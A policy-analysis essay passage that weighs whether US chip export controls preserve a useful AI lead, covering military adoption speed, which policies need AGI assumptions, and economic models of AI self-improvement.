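In 2022 BIS had little public evidence that a lead in language models would help a country defend itself. The best recent evidence comes from hacking. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that Google's Big Sleep system had found serious software flaws that nobody else had reported, and that Anthropic had attributed a largely automated hacking campaign to China. Bogaart and colleagues saw signs by July 2026 that AI was finding such flaws on a large scale. A spy agency can use a better model for this work soon after getting it, because the work requires no new aircraft or factory.

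Most military uses take longer. Buchanan himself said that America's lead in computing power "buys us time" and added, "if we don't use that time, we get zero points." He divided the competition with China into building the best models, spreading them around the world and putting them to use in national security, and said that compute helps most with the first. He gave the example of the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War, but which Germany worked out how to use, overrunning much of Europe in the Second.

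A country could easily waste a lead in AI models by adopting them slowly. If Chinese developers match an American model after three months and China's armed forces need another 18 months to adopt their version, they have it in service after 21 months. If the Pentagon takes two years to adopt the original, China's forces are three months ahead. A longer lead in models would help, but so would faster adoption, and the US government has more direct control over its own agencies than over how fast Chinese engineers work.

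Kapoor and colleagues argue that people and organisations set the pace of AI's effects more than its capabilities do. They accept that AI will transform society and expect models to keep improving quickly. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and hospitals change how they test drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that compares AI with electricity and the internet.

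People who expect superintelligence soon reply that a sufficiently capable system would remove such obstacles itself, for instance by redesigning an agency's procedures or writing its software. That is plausible for office work, but less so where the delay comes from building equipment, training soldiers or persuading a general to trust a machine. A government could also forbid the system from carrying out its own recommendations.

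The value of a lead also depends on the task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) compares leading models with hypothetical ones that improve along the same path more slowly. Suppose the leader's models can handle tasks that take a person 64 hours and the follower's can handle tasks that take 16. Both may still succeed almost every time at a one-hour task. If an army mainly wants help translating messages or sorting satellite images, the follower's models will soon be good enough. But a lead keeps its value when two sides compete to find flaws in each other's software, because no fixed level of ability is enough.

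Adoption depends on the government's own staff, which was the NSCAI's greatest worry. Buchanan said that the Biden administration had hired probably more than a thousand people to work on AI in 2023 and 2024, and that he worried about how much talent the intelligence agencies had lost since. He also mentioned the dismissal of the National Security Agency's chief AI officer. Chip rules can't replace these people, and without them a lead in chips mostly benefits private companies.

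### What depends on AGI

Buchanan's remark that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions" is true of some chip controls but not others. The table groups the assumptions by the policies that rely on them.

| Assumption | Policies that need it |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips help with weapons design or military AI | Any chip control with a military purpose |
| The rival cannot soon make or buy equivalent chips | Any chip control |
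| More compute keeps producing better AI | Controls meant to preserve a broad lead in AI |
| More researchers cannot easily make up for missing chips | Controls meant to preserve a broad lead in AI |
| The government can adopt AI before its rival catches up | Controls meant to turn that lead into security |
| A lead of a few months can become permanent | Controls that rely on AGI being near |

The first two are enough to justify the supercomputer clause. A ban on selling A100s to any civilian company in China is harder to justify that way, because most of the lost sales would have had nothing to do with weapons. The ban also requires some belief that AI in general will keep improving with compute, though not that machines will soon outthink people.

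The expected date of AGI matters most when officials weigh effects that arrive at different times. Refusing to sell chips to China slows Chinese AI quickly, while the main drawback, a stronger Chinese chip industry, takes years to develop. An official who expects AGI in two years can largely ignore what Huawei might sell in ten. One who expects steady progress over decades has to take Huawei's growth seriously and may prefer a small, stable set of restrictions to the largest possible lead.

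The belief that a short lead could become permanent depends on AI improving itself. Whitfill and Wu quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" if AI systems help make smarter ones. When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's recent trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the probability that better research judgement alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, since it assumes that results from single-chip tasks carry over to the largest laboratories.

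There is a tension between this belief and the claim that nothing can replace chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the pace of improvement depends on two numbers: φ, which measures how much past progress helps or hinders new discoveries, and λ, which measures how well research effort turns into progress. With a fixed stock of chips, AI improves itself explosively if

φ + λ > 1, when researchers can easily replace compute (σ > 1)

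φ > 1, when they cannot (σ < 1)

If φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.8, the first condition holds and the second does not. Whitfill and Wu find φ > 1 implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could have set off the same explosion without AI. So if chips are irreplaceable, a software-driven explosion is unlikely, and a few months' lead is less likely to become permanent. If AI researchers can make up for missing experiments, an explosion is more likely, but a rival with few chips for experiments could have one too.

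Advocates of strict controls can answer part of this problem. AI systems that do research need chips to run on, so a rival short of chips would have fewer of these systems, even if they needed few experiments. A leader that keeps adding chips can also keep accelerating without an explosion in software. Both replies depend on how many chips a country can run, but in 2022 BIS chose to limit the speed of each chip.
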